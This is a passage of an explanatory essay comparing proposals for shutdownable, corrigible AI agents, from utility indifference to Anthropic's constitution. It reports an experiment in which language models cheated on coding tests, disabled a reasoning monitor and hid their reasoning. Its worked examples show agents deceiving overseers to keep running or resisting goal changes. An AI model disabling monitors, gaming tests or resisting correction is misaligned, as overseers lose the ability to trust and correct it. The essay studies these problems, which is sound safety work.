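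The third experiment gave three language models 64 coding problems each, with tests that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. When they could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time, but a prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. That prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, so most of the fall may be due to their following an instruction. Attempts to hide their reasoning also fell, from 17% to 0.1%, although the prompt didn't forbid hiding. However, the prompt also dropped the aim of not getting caught, and one model accounted for nearly all the hiding. The models still cheated 92% of the time, as expected, because the method makes an agent accept correction without improving its goal.

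Hudson counts the method's reliance on causal decision theory among its biggest theoretical limitations, along with the missing definition of creating an agent. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what it will cause. An agent that instead treated today's choice as settling what it did yesterday might refuse an update, because refusing earlier would have left it better off now. Hudson thinks training favours causal reasoning by default. A commenter on the forum post replied that language models can adopt other decision theories, and that training adjusts a whole policy instead of single decisions. Hudson agreed that models might adopt other theories and proposed training against it, but was not confident that this would be robust.

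### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley's proposal uses the incomplete preferences described earlier. A *trajectory* is everything that happens to an agent until people shut it down. Thornley wants an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It might prefer 900 punctual trains in one day to 800 in one day, but it would have no preference between any one-day trajectory and any two-day one. "No preference" here means choosing between them at random, however much better one of them becomes.

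Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change its chances of running for different lengths of time. Suppose it will run for one day or two, with equal probability, and make 900 trains punctual each day. By sending misleading reports, it can raise the chance of a second day to 90%, but it will make 20 fewer trains punctual in total. An ordinary maximiser expects 1,350 punctual trains from honesty and 1,690 from deception, so it deceives. Thornley's agent gives each length the same weight whether it is honest or not. If it weights one day and two days equally, it values honesty at 1,350 and deception at 1,330, so it stays honest.

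To train such an agent, developers reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to choose at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes a test in which this method worked well on simple agents. A test on simple agents can't show whether a much more capable agent with more at stake would still have no preference between lengths.

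An agent that ignores how long it is likely to run can perform much worse. Suppose people will shut the agent down after one day, except for a one in 1,000 chance that it runs for a second. It can make 900 trains punctual each day, or spend the first day on repairs, with 700 punctual trains that day and 1,400 the next. If it gives equal weight to running for one day and for two, the first plan is worth 1,350 trains and the second 1,400, so it chooses the repairs. Given the real chance of a second day, this choice loses about 200 punctual trains on average. Hudson similarly objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain, which can reduce performance and falls short of corrigibility.

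The proposal also deals mainly with shutdown. Changing an agent's goal doesn't shorten its trajectory, so the agent may have a preference about the change and resist it, unless its designers treat the change as a shutdown followed by a new agent.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure on the others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

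Suppose the task score ranges from −1 to 1 and has a weight of 1, and the smallest side effect that matters scores −0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22 and 21 for the other four objectives then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Deference has the weight of 34. An agent scores 1 on deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval, so disobeying loses it 68 weighted points. It could gain at most 67 in return from truthfulness, side effects and the task combined.

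Nayebi proves that, in a single-step version of the off-switch game, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and minimises side effects, and only then pursues the task. The agent is averse to disabling the switch even when doing so would improve results. This drops Thornley's premise that an agent cares about tampering only for its consequences. Thorstad counts dropping that premise among the natural responses to the shutdown theorems.

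The agent gives up its own judgement about when to wait. In the earlier example of private evidence, a robot expected 8 from acting and 0 from waiting, because the overseer would wrongly stop it. Nayebi's agent waits anyway and loses the 8. It also waits when the overseer would approve, which takes time and attention at every step.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible. This design benefits people on average if shutdown itself does no harm on average and the overseer stops every action that looks worse than shutdown, which a distracted overseer would fail to do.

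Real systems will learn these objectives imperfectly. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure is *C*ε, where ε combines errors in the learned objectives and in planning, and *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, *C* is about 11, so if ε is 0.01, the chance of failure could be as high as about 11%. Larger gaps reduce *C*, but larger weights also magnify errors in the objectives they multiply. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. But the truthfulness score depends only on whether each statement is true, so an agent can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell.

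### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms would leave out the separate task goal. His agent's only goal is to keep particular people, its *principals*, able to understand, direct and correct it. It runs trains because they asked it to. If they tell it to stop, no other goal conflicts with the instruction, so designers don't have to decide how much weight to give each goal.

Potham and a co-author (2025) apply this idea to large general-purpose models in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, and expect it to prevent the usual drift towards self-preservation. An agent with this goal might still protect itself from a power cut, but only because its principals would otherwise lose control of it. They propose comparing ways for a model to keep track of what its principals want, such as a long conversation, written instructions, or further training.

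These plans have not produced results so far. Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that effectively nobody works on corrigibility full-time and that the field needs experiments. One difficulty is defining "able to correct" well enough to train for it. An agent could try to keep its principals in control by answering their questions, but it could also stop them from taking holidays, which would be a serious misunderstanding of the goal.

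Even a perfect version of this agent depends heavily on its principals. If a railway manager tells it to hide a cracked rail from inspectors, it has no goal of its own that the cracked rail would defeat. It may warn him about the consequences, but if he understands them and insists, its only goal favours obeying him.

### Does corrigibility repair itself?

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers don't have to get this demanding design exactly right, which would make it more practical. A roughly corrigible agent aims to let its overseers find and fix its faults, so it will help them find those that remain. Each correction makes it more helpful with the next. Christiano compared this to a *basin of attraction*, like a valley in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Developers would then only need to build an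 agent close enough to corrigible for these corrections to bring it the rest of the way.

Hudson imagines a similar basin around human values, in which an agent close enough to sharing them wants to share them more fully. Nobody knows how wide this basin is, so developers can't tell when good values alone will make an agent accept correction. Hudson expects a corrigible agent to have a wider basin, because such an agent has no incentive to resist being moved towards the bottom.

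In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, criticised the basin metaphor. He argues that the basin mostly describes ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its faults and fix them. Corrigibility stops the agent from interfering with that process, but doesn't ensure that it will find every serious fault. Gillen expects developers to fix the detectable problems quickly, then run out of evidence to guide them before they reach the most important ones.

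Suppose an agent has 100 faults, tests can reveal 80 of them, and each round of correction removes half of the detectable faults that remain. After seven rounds, fewer than one detectable fault is left on average. The test results look almost perfect, but the agent still has the 20 faults that the tests can't reveal, and correction stops once the tests find nothing more to fix.

Christiano's argument relies on the agent to point out some of those 20, and it might well do so for the ones it can recognise. It may know, for example, that it guesses when a timetable is ambiguous. But if its idea of what counts as a correction is wrong, it will probably see nothing to report. Carey's robot with the mistyped sign is an extreme case, since nothing people tell it about which action is harmful changes its choice. The basin may be wide for some faults and absent for others, and developers can't tell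 from an agent's general willingness to help which kind of fault remains.

### A cost that Anthropic accepts

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and which it uses to train them. The constitution gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree, object through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong. Claude should not express disagreement by deceiving people, sabotaging work, copying itself out of Anthropic's control, or resisting shutdown or retraining.

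Anthropic acknowledges that a model that never acts against oversight will also hold back when acting against it would be ethical and good. Anthropic hopes the losses from such cases are small, but says they might not be, and accepts them because people can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough.

A rule against resisting overseers can do more good than harm even if the model is usually right. Suppose a model is convinced on 1,000 occasions that it should resist. On 900 of them it is right, and resisting would do 1 unit of good each time. On the other 100 it is wrong, and resisting would do 20 units of harm each time. The rule then gives up 900 units of good to prevent 2,000 units of harm. Better tools for inspecting models would reduce this loss by helping people tell the two kinds of case apart, so that they could allow resistance when the model is right and forbid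 it when it is wrong. These figures are invented, and Anthropic gives no estimate.

Unlike Harms, Anthropic also wants the model to have good values of its own. It combines these with a priority on safety because people can still correct the model if training fails to produce good values, and the model's values may still keep it from doing harm if training fails to make it respect oversight. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first but weigh its priorities together, so the ranking is less strict than Nayebi's.

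It also limits how much depends on the overseers. If someone steals the model, or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people or resist shutdown, so bad overseers may lose its help but still be able to retrain it. All this is what Anthropic wants, but training may produce a model that behaves differently.

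### Which cost each proposal accepts

Depending on the design, the drawback is worse task performance, an agent that doesn't plan for its own correction, or greater dependence on whoever gives the orders.

| Proposal | Lost task performance | Lost foresight | Dependence on overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference (causal version) | Little before a press | Large: plans as if nobody will press | They must act in time |
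| Corrigibility Transformation | None before the first request, in theory | Large: plans as if it will refuse | They must control the channels well |
| Same-length preferences | Some, when it plans for unlikely lengths | Partial: ignores how likely each length is | They must know when to shut it down |
| Ranked objectives | Waiting, and good actions that overseers block | Little | Heavy: they approve every action |
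| Corrigibility as the only goal | Whatever people fail to ask for | Little | Heaviest: no other goal |
| Anthropic's constitution | Good actions it may not take | Little | Reduced by the right to refuse |

The first three proposals remove the agent's reason to resist by making it disregard some fact about its own shutdown. They can work with almost any task goal, including a bad one, but they give the agent no reason of its own to prepare for a handover. The other three let the agent take a coming shutdown into account, and rely on its priorities to stop it from using that knowledge to resist.

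Designers can recover some of the lost foresight by changing the task. Hudson suggests using the original goal to make sure the agent keeps people informed and shutdown does no harm. For instance, designers could score the dispatching agent on whether written orders are always ready for a human. With the figures used earlier, 10 fewer trains would run on time on a full day, but 400 more would after a noon shutdown, so the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of a shutdown is above about 2.4%. The designers have to think of the precaution themselves, because the agent won't come up with it.

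Dependence on overseers is harder to reduce through the agent's design. If the agent may resist overseers it judges to be bad, people can't correct it when that judgement is faulty. Anthropic's compromise lets the model withhold its help but not resist correction. Hudson looks for protection outside the agent, in rules about who may send which updates, enforced by company commitments, regulation or oversight bodies.
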